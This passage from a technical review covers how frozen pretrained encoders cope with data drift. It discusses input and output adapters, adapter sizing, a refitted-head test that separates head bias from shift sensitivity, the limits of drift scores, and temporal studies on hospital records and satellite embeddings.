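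The method in *Adapt the Data, Not the Model* needs labels from the new hospital. It also needs gradients from the frozen model, but Gotfrid and colleagues include closed scoring services, which return only predictions, among their target systems. Training the adapter through a stand-in model might get around this. In their tests, an adapter trained with one type of network kept between 53% and 103% of its gain when used with two others without retraining. They also say that hospitals could avoid recertification because the predictor doesn't change. A regulator might disagree, since the adapter changes the predictions that doctors receive.

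Meng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Source-Free Time-Series Adaptation Really Require Updating the Encoder?*, compared adapting a model's input with updating its encoder, using no new labels. The models recognised activities such as jogging from phone motion sensors, and each was tested on a different person from the one it was trained on. Over nine transfers, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) was 60.8 with no adaptation, 60.7 after updating the encoder, 69.9 with an input adapter that adjusts the strength and timing of the signal's frequencies, and 62.5 when the adapter and encoder were trained together. Without reliable labels, updating the encoder seems to have done more harm than good.

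Correcting both the input and the output of a frozen encoder can work better than correcting either alone. In *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026) graded stained tissue images with a frozen encoder and a linear head trained on another hospital's labels, and estimated their corrections from unlabelled images. With the pathology encoder UNI, the average macro-F1 over six transfers was 0.566 without correction. Adjusting the images to match those from the hospital that supplied the labels raised it to 0.689. Rescaling each number in the representation to the new hospital's average and spread, then training the head on the result, gave 0.686. Using both corrections gave 0.748.

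These corrections can also hurt performance. In one of the six transfers, adjusting the images lowered macro-F1 from 0.564 to 0.335. Lee, Gallardo and Kanan suggest this happened because the new hospital's images came from only 15 patients, too few to estimate the correction well.

Input correction also assumes that drift has distorted the measurements and not the world they describe. In *Unsupervised Unlearning of Concept Drift with Autoencoders*, Artelt, Malialis and colleagues (2022) simulated faulty pressure sensors in a water network where 31 models used the readings. They learned one linear map (with a constant term) that makes the readings look as they did before the fault, so none of the models has to change. They recommend this for sensor faults but not for changes in water demand. If demand really rises, a map that makes the readings look like last year's removes information the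 models need. In 62 of their 200 scenarios, the map could not make the readings look more like the earlier ones, so they left those scenarios out of the plotted results.

For data in tables, such as lists of app features, Nguyen, Jawhar and Chesneau (2026), in *TFM-Retouche*, put an input adapter in front of TabICLv2, a pretrained model that predicts from labelled example rows without retraining. The adapter computes

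g(x) = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ δ(x)

where δ is a small trainable network, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and α sets the strength of the correction for each feature. Since α starts at 0.02, the model at first receives almost the original input. After training, a check on held-out data removes the adapter unless it improves the score by at least 0.5%. A team maintaining a model under drift could use the same check after every update.

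On 51 datasets, the adapter raised TabICLv2's Elo rating, which summarises head-to-head comparisons between methods, from 1595 to 1608. Tuning the adapter for each dataset and combining several versions raised it to 1651. The unmodified model was not tuned or combined in this way, so the adapter alone accounts for 13 of the 56 points. That is much less than the uncertainty on each rating, which is about 60 points or more. None of the datasets tested drift.

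### Evidence for correcting the prediction

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, added small networks to frozen forecasting models. Their δ-Adapter can change the input, the forecast or both:

input: x + δ · A_in(x)
forecast: F(x) + δ · A_out(F(x), x)

Every output of the two networks lies between −1 and 1, so no value can change by more than δ, which is 0.1 in most of the experiments.

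The limit matters because a correction in the right direction can still be too large. Suppose the true values differ from the frozen forecast by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the adapter proposes corrections of 1, −1 and 0. Scaling the corrections by δ = 0.15 leaves errors of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3, which reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.14 to 0.095. At δ = 0.3 the sum returns to 0.14, and any larger δ makes the forecast worse than the frozen one. Liang and colleagues prove that the best δ is the average product of error and correction divided by the average squared correction, and that the benefit disappears at twice that value.

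With iTransformer, an established forecasting model, correcting the input lowered the mean squared error on exchange rates from 0.383 to 0.348, and correcting the output lowered it to 0.349. On road traffic, correcting the input lowered the error from 0.475 to 0.470, and correcting the output lowered it to 0.461. Using both corrections beat LoRA in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by a few per cent.

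Liang and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that correcting the input matters most. Correcting the output gave the lower error on electricity use, traffic and weather with all five forecasting models they tried. Correcting the input did so on two of the four datasets of electrical transformer temperatures. A team that has the resources should test both on its own later data.

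### How large to make the adapter

Sabbah and colleagues describe an encoder with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units but don't give the size of its representation or bottleneck. For illustration, assume the encoder reads 300 features and outputs 64 numbers, and the adapter has a bottleneck of m = 16.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder layer | 300 × 256 + 256 | 77,056 |
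| Second encoder layer | 256 × 128 + 128 | 32,896 |
| Third encoder layer | 128 × 64 + 64 | 8,256 |
| **Frozen total** | | **118,208** |
| Adapter | 2 × 16 × 64 + 64 + 16 | 2,128 |
| Head for two classes | 64 × 2 + 2 | 130 |
| **Trainable total** | | **2,258** |

The update trains about 2% as many parameters as the encoder has. With this encoder, other placements need more. The same bottleneck placed before the encoder has 9,916 parameters, because its input and output each have 300 features. Bottleneck modules after each of the three layers have 14,832 in total, and rank-16 LoRA on all three layers has 18,112.

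The width m sets how many independent directions the correction can take in the 64-dimensional representation. A small m is enough if drift moves all inputs in a few common ways, but not if each malware family moves differently. A larger m also adds parameters to estimate from the same labels. Sabbah and colleagues limit each update to 2,000 labelled apps, fewer than the 2,258 parameters in this example. A sensible procedure is to train the head alone first, then try adapters with m = 4, 16 and 64 (580, 2,128 and 8,320 parameters), and keep the smallest adapter beyond which more width doesn't improve accuracy on later held-out data.

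Choosing a size this way also uses labels. The smallest training setting in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, which keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a new head, used 361 labels for training and 1,544 for validation. The heads there ranged from 4,600 parameters for one model to 594,000 for another, so a team should count the head's parameters as well as the adapter's.

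Papers that call their adapters tiny usually compare them with very large models. The δ-Adapter for TabPFN has 3 million parameters, compared with TabPFN's 48 million, but that is about 25 times as many as the whole encoder in the table. *Learning What to Share* (2026) retested the δ-Adapter against another correction method in 132 settings, where the δ-Adapter had a median of 752 times as many trainable parameters. At full size, the δ-Adapter was more accurate on average than the other method with all three forecasting models. When the researchers narrowed it to bring it closer to the other method's size, it was less accurate on average with two of the three, so much of its advantage seems to come from size.

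The adapter's form can matter as much as its size. When Meng and colleagues replaced their 62,595-parameter frequency adapter with an ordinary 62,835-parameter network that worked directly on the motion signal, macro-F1 fell from 69.9 to 63.5.

### Storing representations

When the adapter sits after the encoder, the team can train it on stored representations, which take up little space. At four bytes per number, a 64-number representation takes 256 bytes, so the representations of a million apps take 256 megabytes.

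Storing the encoder's outputs saves more computation when the encoder is larger or training takes more passes. With the 307-million-parameter DINOv3 model, training on 10,000 images for ten passes takes about 8 quadrillion multiplications in the encoder if the outputs are not stored, and 0.8 quadrillion if they are. An input adapter takes about 16 quadrillion, because the encoder's output changes whenever the adapter does, and each pass has to run the encoder both forwards and backwards. For modules inside the encoder, the team can store only the values that enter the first trainable layer. With an output correction, the team can store the frozen model's predictions, since they never change.

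Stored representations stay valid only while the encoder and the input scaling remain the same. Training that randomly alters its inputs, for example by cropping images differently in each pass, needs a separate representation for every altered copy. The team should keep the original inputs where it is allowed to, because a new encoder can't compute its representations from the old ones.

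## Testing whether the frozen representation is still good enough

Accuracy can fall in a new window for two reasons. The head may be applying an outdated rule to z, which a new head can fix with little effort. Or z may no longer separate the classes, in which case no head or adapter placed after the encoder can help. To find out which has happened, a team can train a new head on a modest number of labelled examples from the new window and compare three accuracies.

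### The refitted-head test

1. Score the deployed model, with its old head, on held-out data from the period that supplied the head's training data.
2. Draw a random sample from the new window, label it, and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Score the old head on the test part.
4. Train a new head from scratch on the training part, leave the encoder unchanged, and score the new head on the same test part.

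Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, define two quantities from these accuracies:

b = (refitted head on new data) − (old head on new data)

s = (old head on old data) − (refitted head on new data)

They call b the linear head bias and s the shift sensitivity. Adding the two cancels the refitted head's accuracy and leaves the total drop:

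b + s = (old head on old data) − (old head on new data)

So b is the part of the drop that a new head recovers, and s is the part that remains.

One of the datasets, Camelyon17, contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a small patch of a scan contains breast cancer. Across three self-supervised encoders, the refitted head averaged 89.8% on scans from outside the training hospitals, with b = 8.8 and s = 1.6. The old head therefore averaged 89.8 + 1.6 = 91.4% on the old data and 89.8 − 8.8 = 81.0% on the new. Refitting recovered 8.8 of the 10.4 points lost.

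With 2,000 test examples from each period, the 95% margin of error on s is about ±1.8 points, so a team could not distinguish an s of 1.6 from zero. The estimate of b is usually more precise because both heads are evaluated on the same test examples.

A shortage of labels inflates s. The refitted head usually has far fewer labels to learn from than the old head had, which lowers its accuracy and can make a good encoder look inadequate. Shi and colleagues trained each refitted head on 10% of the new hospital data and tested it on the other 90%, repeating this over ten splits. In a large dataset, 10% can be far more labels than a maintenance update provides. To check for a shortage, a team can refit the head on half its labels and then on all of them. If accuracy is higher with all of them, part of s comes from the shortage.

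A linear head can also predict poorly when z contains the information it needs, as in the earlier toy case where the label is 1 exactly when u and v differ. Before concluding that the encoder is inadequate, a team should refit an adapter and head together.

The refit has to follow the same procedure in every window, or a change of settings will look like drift. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026), a study of satellite-data representations, fixes the head's design, settings and data splits in advance. For its largest datasets, it repeats the fit on five random subsamples. It also notes that refitting the head for each window measures how much useful information the representation holds, not how well a head left in place would perform. A team needs both figures, and b is the difference between them.

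### Results on eight algorithms and six datasets

Shi and colleagues compared three self-supervised methods that train an encoder to represent two altered copies of an image similarly, four kinds of autoencoder, which learn to reconstruct the image, and ordinary supervised training. They used two artificial datasets, two realistic ones, and versions of the realistic ones with a misleading pattern added to the training data. The table gives averages for three of the datasets. The first two accuracy columns were calculated from the published b, s and refitted accuracy.

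| Dataset and encoder | Old head, old data | Old head, new data | Refitted head, new data | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, self-supervised | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, autoencoder | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 47.6 |
| Camelyon17, self-supervised | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Camelyon17, autoencoder | 86.7 | 55.2 | 86.9 | 31.7 | −0.2 |
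| Camelyon17, supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| FMoW, self-supervised | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| FMoW, autoencoder | 27.8 | 15.5 | 22.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| FMoW, supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 6.9 | 37.7 |

Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a plane. In the training data, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the new data the pairs are random, and the model has to classify the photograph. With their old heads, all three kinds of encoder scored about 51%, chance level, so the difference between the encoders didn't show in the deployed models' accuracy. With refitted heads, the self-supervised encoders reached 86.1% and the supervised one 51.5%. The supervised encoder had learned to recognize the digit and had kept almost no information about the photograph.

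The second artificial dataset, CdSprites, consists of coloured shapes, and in the training data the colour fully determined the shape. After refitting, the self-supervised encoders identified the shape 82.7% of the time and the supervised one 44.0%, where guessing gives 33.3%. When colour and shape were only partly correlated in training, a classifier using either kind of encoder could identify the shape perfectly. Full correlation is close to the worst case for supervised pretraining, and it is rare in real data.

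A milder version of the same problem appeared on real scans. Shi and colleagues built a Camelyon17 training set in which every healthy patch came from two hospitals and every cancerous patch from a third, so an encoder could tell the classes apart by recognising the hospital. After refitting, accuracy was 80.9% for the self-supervised encoders, 83.1% for the autoencoders and 73.4% for the supervised encoder.

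The old head's score is a poor guide to the encoder's quality, as the autoencoders show on the ordinary Camelyon17 data. With the old head, their accuracy fell to 55.2% on the new data, far below that of the other encoders. With a refitted head, it was 86.9%, slightly higher than on the old data.

### Why low sensitivity is not high accuracy

The task in FMoW is to name the type of site shown in a satellite image, such as an airport or a hospital. The scores are for the region of the world where the model does worst. The supervised encoder was more accurate on the new data than the self-supervised encoders, at 35.6% against 29.6%, even though its shift sensitivity was much higher (s = 37.7 against 9.1). Its accuracy fell from 73.3%, while the self-supervised encoders started at 38.7% and had less accuracy to lose.

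Shift sensitivity measures how much an encoder's performance changes from its own starting point. An encoder that gave every input the same z would have an s of about zero, because its predictions would be equally poor in both periods. On FMoW, the autoencoders come closest to this, with the lowest s and the lowest accuracy. Shi and colleagues suggest that reconstruction uses capacity on fine image detail. Their autoencoders reconstruct the whole image, so the result may not apply to the masked reconstruction that Sabbah and colleagues used for apps.

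A team choosing between encoders should therefore compare their refitted accuracy on the new data. A low s instead means, as Shi and colleagues stress, that accuracy measured before deployment is a reasonable forecast of accuracy afterwards.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in data spanning decades, where frozen pretrained encoders were less accurate within the training period but decayed more slowly. Its results form a matrix in which M_ij is the score on period j of a model trained on all data up to period i. For a frozen encoder, a team can run the refitted-head test using this kind of matrix. If i is the old period and j is the new one, b is M_jj − M_ij and s is M_ii − M_jj. The refitted head here is trained on old and new data together, so b also depends on how well one head can fit both periods.

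### Separating harder data from a stale model

A large s does not prove that the encoder has lost information, because the new data may simply be harder. Malware authors may have learned to imitate ordinary apps so closely that any model would make more mistakes. To check, a team can train a reference model, encoder included, with labelled data from the new window. If R is its accuracy on that window, then

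s = [(old head on old data) − R] + [R − (refitted head on new data)]

The first bracket is the change in difficulty, and the second is the price of keeping the encoder frozen.

Suppose a reference model trained on the new data had reached 90.0% in the Camelyon17 example. Then 1.4 of the 1.6 points in s would come from harder scans and 0.2 from the frozen encoder. If the reference model had reached 95.0%, the frozen encoder would be lowering accuracy by 5.2 points, and s would be small only because the new scans were 3.6 points easier. Shi and colleagues did not train reference models on the new data, so their s values, including the 37.7 on FMoW, combine the two effects.

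Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, express the same check as a ratio:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t, so the denominator is the accuracy of a reference model trained on period τ. They tested models on Yearbook, a collection of American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, where the task is to classify the pupil's gender. Around 1970 the accuracy of one model fell from about 99% on its own period to 77% on later ones, but the average ratio stayed close to 90%, so a reference model would have scored about 77 / 0.9 = 86%. Of the 22-point drop, roughly 13 points came from harder portraits, and an up-to-date model could have recovered only about 9.

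The ratio also shows how long a model lasts. Iovine and colleagues define the stability horizon as the number of periods for which the ratio stays above a chosen level. On a version of FMoW ordered by year, with a level of 0.6, a model fine-tuned on each year in turn lasted 5.1 years on average. A pipeline built on contrastive pretraining lasted 2.9 years, although the two had nearly the same accuracy within the training period (32.5% and 32.8%). A level of 0.6 is lenient, since a model can lose up to 40% of the attainable accuracy before falling below it.

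If the new window has few labels, a reference model trained on them alone may do worse than the refitted head, which makes the new data look harder than they are. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 for cases where the older model does better. If the reference model does worse than the refitted head, the team has too few labels for this check, but it could instead train the reference model on old and new data together.

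In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) worked with image collections that mix several styles or sources. They fine-tuned a network on some sources, froze it, and trained a linear head on data that included the new source. They compared this with training a whole network on the same mixture. The linear head usually came close to the full network, but fell about 5 points short on a few sources.

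This result is encouraging for frozen encoders, but the frozen network of Rosenfeld and colleagues had already learned the task from labels. When they ran the same test on a network that had only general pretraining, the linear head did not reliably do well. An encoder trained without task labels may therefore have a larger gap to the reference model, and a team should measure that gap at the start of deployment to avoid mistaking it for drift later.

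### Drift scores on representations

The refitted-head test needs labels, which can take weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, a team can measure how far the distribution of z has moved. Sabbah and colleagues compute two distances for each dimension of the representation and average each distance over all dimensions.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of old and new values that lie below the threshold. It runs from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose one number in z takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often in the old data. If each value rises by 0.5, the KS distance is 0.25 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. If only the largest value changes, from 3 to 43, the KS distance is again 0.25 but the Wasserstein distance is 10.

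Sabbah and colleagues compare each window with the previous one and with a fixed pool from the initialisation period. The second comparison catches slow drift. If a number in z rises by 0.1 every year, the Wasserstein distance from the previous year is always 0.1, but after ten years the distance from the initialisation period is 1.0.

Both distances are above zero even without drift, because any two samples differ by chance. Two samples of 100 values from the same distribution have a KS distance of about 0.12 on average, and two samples of 2,000 about 0.03. Sabbah and colleagues therefore draw the same number of representations from every window. Wasserstein distances also depend on the scale of each number in the representation, so a few widely spread numbers can dominate the average. Dividing each number by its standard deviation in the initialisation period prevents this.

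A drift alarm based on a distance needs a threshold, and a badly chosen one makes the alarm useless. A team that tests each of 64 independent numbers at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm in 96% of windows. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. The population stability index, a histogram comparison common in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The KS test averaged 0.4 days or fewer at every batch size. Sabbah and colleagues tested a rule that retrained the adapter and head whenever a drift score passed a preset threshold. The score passed the threshold in every window of every run, so the rule did not distinguish the years that needed this larger update from those that didn't.

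#### Scores that rise without harm

A representation can move in directions that don't affect the head's output. For example, if a head computes 2z₁ + 0·z₂ and z₂ rises by 5 for every input, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of z₂ is 5 and the KS distance may reach 1, but no prediction changes.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested drift monitors on two public chest X-ray classifiers. They moved every representation along a direction that the classification layer cancels out, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. When they altered the images, for example with blur or noise, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

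In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a chest X-ray classifier through 239,235 images from a Canadian hospital group. Their detector, which combined an autoencoder's representation with the classifier's outputs, picked up the natural shift when COVID-19 arrived, while the average AUROC hardly changed. A stable average does not rule out harm, though, because in their simulated shifts, scores for single diagnoses were more likely to change than averages over all of them.

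#### Scores that stay flat despite harm

Drift scores depend only on the inputs, so they cannot detect pure concept shift. If the apps look the same but the labels reverse, the distribution of z does not change and both distances stay at their chance level, although the old head is now wrong about every app. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in simulations from two domains, where pure concept shift produced zero change in every label-free measure. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free detectors rely on the assumption that inputs and their relation to labels usually change together.

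The scores also miss any change in features that the encoder ignores, even if detection gets worse as a result. Computing the same scores on the raw features can reveal such a change.

A score that compares each number in z separately can miss drift even when the drift does change z. Suppose z is (0, 0) for half of the old inputs and (1, 1) for the other half, while it is (0, 1) for half of the new inputs and (1, 0) for the other half. Each number is still 0 half the time, so both KS distances are zero, although no new input has the same z as an old one. Averaging the distances can also hide a change. If one number out of 64 shifts so far that its old and new values no longer overlap, the mean KS distance rises by only about 0.016, so a team should check the largest distance as well as the mean.

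Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors, has a similar weakness. If z changes from (100, 1) to (100, −1), the cosine distance is 0.0002, but the sign of the second number may decide the class. For this reason, *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) argues against treating a small cosine distance as evidence that nothing useful has changed.

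Monitoring the outputs as well catches some harmful shifts that a representation monitor misses. Badea and colleagues shifted the representation in two further networks just enough to change the outputs. Predictions got worse, but the representation monitor raised no alarm in any of six trials, while the output monitor caught the four larger shifts. In their main experiment, the average change in predicted probabilities forecast the rise in Brier score, a measure of error in probabilities, with about half the error of a simple baseline. The representation scores did no better than the baseline. A representation score, however, gave the best forecasts of losses in AUROC. Both classifiers were weak on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, so these rankings may not hold for better classifiers.

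None of these monitors can replace a small random sample of labels. With 200 labelled inputs from the new window, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about ±5.5 points, which is enough to detect a fall from 90%, whatever kind of shift caused it.

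## How frozen encoders have held up on data from later years

Studies that train on early years and test on later ones differ in which parts of the model they update, so their reported drops in performance measure different things. If the encoder and head both stay unchanged, the drop combines what a new head could recover (the head bias) with what it could not (the shift sensitivity). If a study pretrains on old data and then fine-tunes every weight on new labels, the drop is the performance still lost because the pretraining data is old.

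### Hospital records from 2009 to 2021

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing the frozen-encoder design over a long period. It used electronic health records (EHR) from Stanford's hospitals. Each patient's history is a sequence of days, and each day is a set of medical codes for diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures.

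1. They pretrained an encoder on records from 2009 to 2012 by having it predict the next day's codes.
2. They froze the encoder and used its output, 800 numbers per patient, to represent people admitted to hospital.
3. On admissions from 2009 to 2012, they trained a separate logistic-regression head for each of four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days of discharge.
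4. They tested the unchanged encoder and heads on admissions from 2013–2016 and 2017–2021, and kept all test patients out of the pretraining data.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of head on count-based features, a long list of yes-or-no entries that record which codes appeared in the last day, week or month, or earlier. They also left these heads unchanged.

| Outcome | Test years | AUROC decay, frozen encoder | AUROC decay, count-based features |
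|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 2013–2021, average | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

After five to nine years, the average decay was 3% with the frozen encoder and 7% with the count-based features. These averages cover only tasks with a visible decline. The count-based models clearly degraded on long stays and intensive care, so the averages appear to exclude readmission, where the frozen encoder decayed more. Except on readmission, the frozen encoder ranked patients better than the count-based features in both the early and the later years, so lower initial accuracy does not explain its smaller decay.

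The readmission result may reflect how well the pretraining task matches the outcome. Guo and colleagues pretrained several versions of the encoder and found that the versions that predicted codes better also gave better heads for predicting long stays and intensive care. The link was weak to strong for deaths, and they report none for readmission. They suggest that predicting codes helps most when a code directly describes the outcome, which may not be true of every clinical task.

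Results for calibration were mixed. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can stay the same even when all the predicted risks have become too high. Guo and colleagues also trained networks of the same design from scratch on the 2009–2012 labels. The frozen encoder matched or beat these networks on every measure except calibration in 2017–2021, when its calibration was worse for long stays and deaths. A team that acts on a fixed risk threshold should therefore check calibration as well as AUROC.

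Guo and colleagues trained up-to-date models for each later year, but only on the count-based features. They did not refit heads on the frozen encoder, so it is unclear how much of the encoder's 3% loss comes from head bias, which a new head would recover, and how much from shift sensitivity.

Guo and colleagues also found that larger pretraining sets improve robustness, but their larger sets were more recent too. They increased the pretraining set from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients, trained heads on admissions from 2009 to 2019 and tested them on admissions from 2020–2021. The smallest pretraining set covered 2009–2012 and the largest 2009–2019, and they acknowledge that recency may explain some of the improvement. Pretraining on equal amounts of data from different years would separate the effects of size and recency, and researchers have since done this with text.

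The study covers one hospital system and four outcomes. Its largest encoder had 42 million parameters.

### Why Wild-Time found no such advantage

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 training methods on six tasks with dated examples, training each model on the earlier years and testing it on the later ones. No method was consistently better than ordinary supervised training. That includes the two self-supervised methods, SimCLR, which is contrastive, and SwaV, which trains an encoder to put altered copies of an image into the same cluster.

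| Task | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | SimCLR, later years | SwaV, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school portraits (Yearbook) | 98.0 | 79.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Land use in satellite images (FMoW-Time) | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | – | – |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | – | – |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | – | – |
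| Field of research papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | – | – |

The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for deaths, where they are AUROC on a 100-point scale. Yao and colleagues chose datasets that showed substantial drops, so these losses are probably larger than those of a typical deployed model. The losses also do not always grow with time. On Yearbook, where the training data ended at 1970, models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

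Yao and colleagues ran SimCLR and SwaV only on the two image tasks in *Wild-Time*, so they did not test self-supervised pretraining on hospital records. Their results therefore conflict less with the Stanford study than they seem to.

The studies also use different comparison models. The Stanford figures of 3% and 7% compare the frozen encoder with a logistic regression on count-based features, whereas the baseline in *Wild-Time* is a neural network trained on the labels. Guo and colleagues claim only that the frozen encoder did at least as well as networks trained on the labels. If much of the encoder's advantage over logistic regression comes from replacing simple features with a neural network, a network trained on the labels would share that advantage.

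The pretraining tasks also differ. Predicting a patient's next codes is close to predicting what will happen to that patient. Matching two altered copies of a satellite image is much less related to classifying land use, and the encoder may discard details that the head needs.

Even ordinary models can hold up very differently over time on what looks like the same task. In *Wild-Time*, AUROC for death in hospital fell by 18 points, with a large spread between training runs, while Guo and colleagues saw no clear decline for deaths with their count-based features. Differences in the inputs may explain much of this gap. *Wild-Time* represented each admission by its diagnosis and treatment codes from the ICD-9 system, which US hospitals replaced with ICD-10 in October 2015, during the test period. The Stanford features also included drugs and laboratory tests. The Stanford encoder also received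 each code with its broader parent categories, so a rare or unfamiliar code could still share a category with familiar ones.

Later work has not produced a general rule either. Holzinger and Colletti found that frozen encoders decayed more slowly, while Iovine and colleagues found that contrastive pretraining went out of date sooner than fine-tuning. Neither result answers the hospital question, which would require pretraining an encoder on the early hospital records in *Wild-Time* and testing it against the ordinary network on the later ones.

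### Satellite encoders that read each new year's images

Two satellite encoders, AlphaEarth from Google DeepMind and TESSERA from the University of Cambridge, convert a year of observations into one vector for each 10-metre square of land. Their developers publish the vectors, so users need only train a head. The encoder's weights stay frozen, but each year's vectors are computed from that year's images, so a field's vector changes if the farmer switches from corn to soybeans.

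Images from a new year are also fairly similar to those such an encoder was pretrained on, because the satellites record the same bands at the same resolution and corn goes through roughly the same growth cycle every summer. Both encoders came out after the years in the tests below, so their pretraining data may include those years. The tests therefore mainly measure how well a head trained on earlier years works on vectors from later ones, and show little about how an encoder performs on data recorded after its pretraining.

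#### Crop maps

Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, trained crop classifiers on 2017–2021 data from five US counties and tested them on the same fields in 2022–2023. Macro-F1 was 0.95 with the AlphaEarth vectors and between 0.61 and 0.64 with each of three small sets of hand-designed features, such as how green a field becomes and when.

In a second test, for each test year from 2020 to 2023, AlphaEarth classifiers trained only on earlier years scored between 0.89 and 0.96. Classifiers trained on every year except the test year, including later ones, scored between 0.89 and 0.97. Including later years therefore seems to have added little, which suggests that the relation between vector and crop is stable over a few years.

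Three features of the design make the 0.95 look better than it might be elsewhere:

- The same fields appear in training and testing, so a classifier can partly rely on location. In a related test on three crops, knowing only the county gave a macro-F1 of 0.71. Location alone cannot explain the result, however, because fields rotate between crops. On average, the crop in 40% of a field's years differed from the one recorded for 2019.
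- The crop labels come from a US government map that is itself the output of a classifier. AlphaEarth's training data include land-cover records, and Goyal and colleagues did not test whether these overlap with the map.
- The hand-designed sets had only four to six features each, which makes them a weak comparison.

Classifiers transferred much less well to new places than to new years. The AlphaEarth classifiers scored 0.83 on counties left out of training, with a smaller set of crops. When Goyal and colleagues moved classifiers between the United States and India, those using AlphaEarth kept only 16–28% of the macro-F1 that local training gave, while those using seasonal greenness curves kept 60–93%. Training only on fifty labelled fields per crop from the new country worked better than adding those fields to the old country's training data.

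#### Wildfires

Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026), in *When Local Gains Fail to Transfer*, used a logistic regression head on the vectors from the year before a fire to predict which land would burn. To test it over time, they trained the head on an August 2023 fire on Mount Parnitha, near Athens, and applied it to an August 2024 fire at Varnavas, 12 kilometres away. The table gives the AUROC at Varnavas for heads trained on different data. The last column uses yearly summaries of three vegetation and moisture indices instead of an encoder.

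| Training data for the head | TESSERA | AlphaEarth | Index summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 2023 fire in another region (range over four) | 0.628–0.721 | 0.616–0.758 | 0.638–0.790 |
| All four of those fires together | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.772 |
| Parnitha, 2023 | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| Parnitha and the four other fires | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.771 |
| Varnavas itself, 2024 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.814 |

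With TESSERA, the head trained on the nearby fire scored 0.040 lower than one trained at Varnavas, while heads trained on single fires in other regions scored 0.091 to 0.183 lower. Stark and colleagues conclude that one mapped fire in a region is enough to forecast which land is at risk in later fires there.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Training on the four distant fires together worked almost as well as training on the nearby one (0.765 against 0.772), so the amount and variety of training data may matter as much as closeness. With AlphaEarth, the head trained on Tenerife did better than the one trained on Parnitha. When Stark and colleagues reversed the direction, training at Varnavas and testing at Parnitha, the TESSERA head lost 0.29. They had only one pair of fires, and because the two fires burned different land, the test changes the place slightly as well as the year.

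The regional tests, which used four fires from 2023, are more informative about the encoders. Heads trained on three of the fires and tested on the fourth lost an average of 0.18 with TESSERA, 0.15 with AlphaEarth and 0.06 with the index summaries. Training on a modest number of labelled blocks of land from the new fire restored much of the encoders' advantage. The vectors contained the necessary information, but the rule for using it differed from fire to fire, so a new head can repair this kind of loss.

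#### A benchmark within single years

*Analemma* (López-Cifuentes, Martínez-Ferrer and Bravo Pérez-Villar, 2026) compares frozen encoders on six datasets of satellite images over time. It does not measure ageing, because none of its tests trains on early years and evaluates on later ones. "Temporal" in this benchmark refers to the sequence of images each model reads, which usually covers one year.

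It does measure how much a frozen encoder helps when labels are scarce or plentiful, which matters for updates. Only two pretrained encoders, TESSERA and OlmoEarth v1.3-Base, ranked above a network trained from scratch on monthly images. In identifying tree types, TESSERA led that network by 22.4 points when both had 1% of the labels and by 6.5 points when both had all of them.

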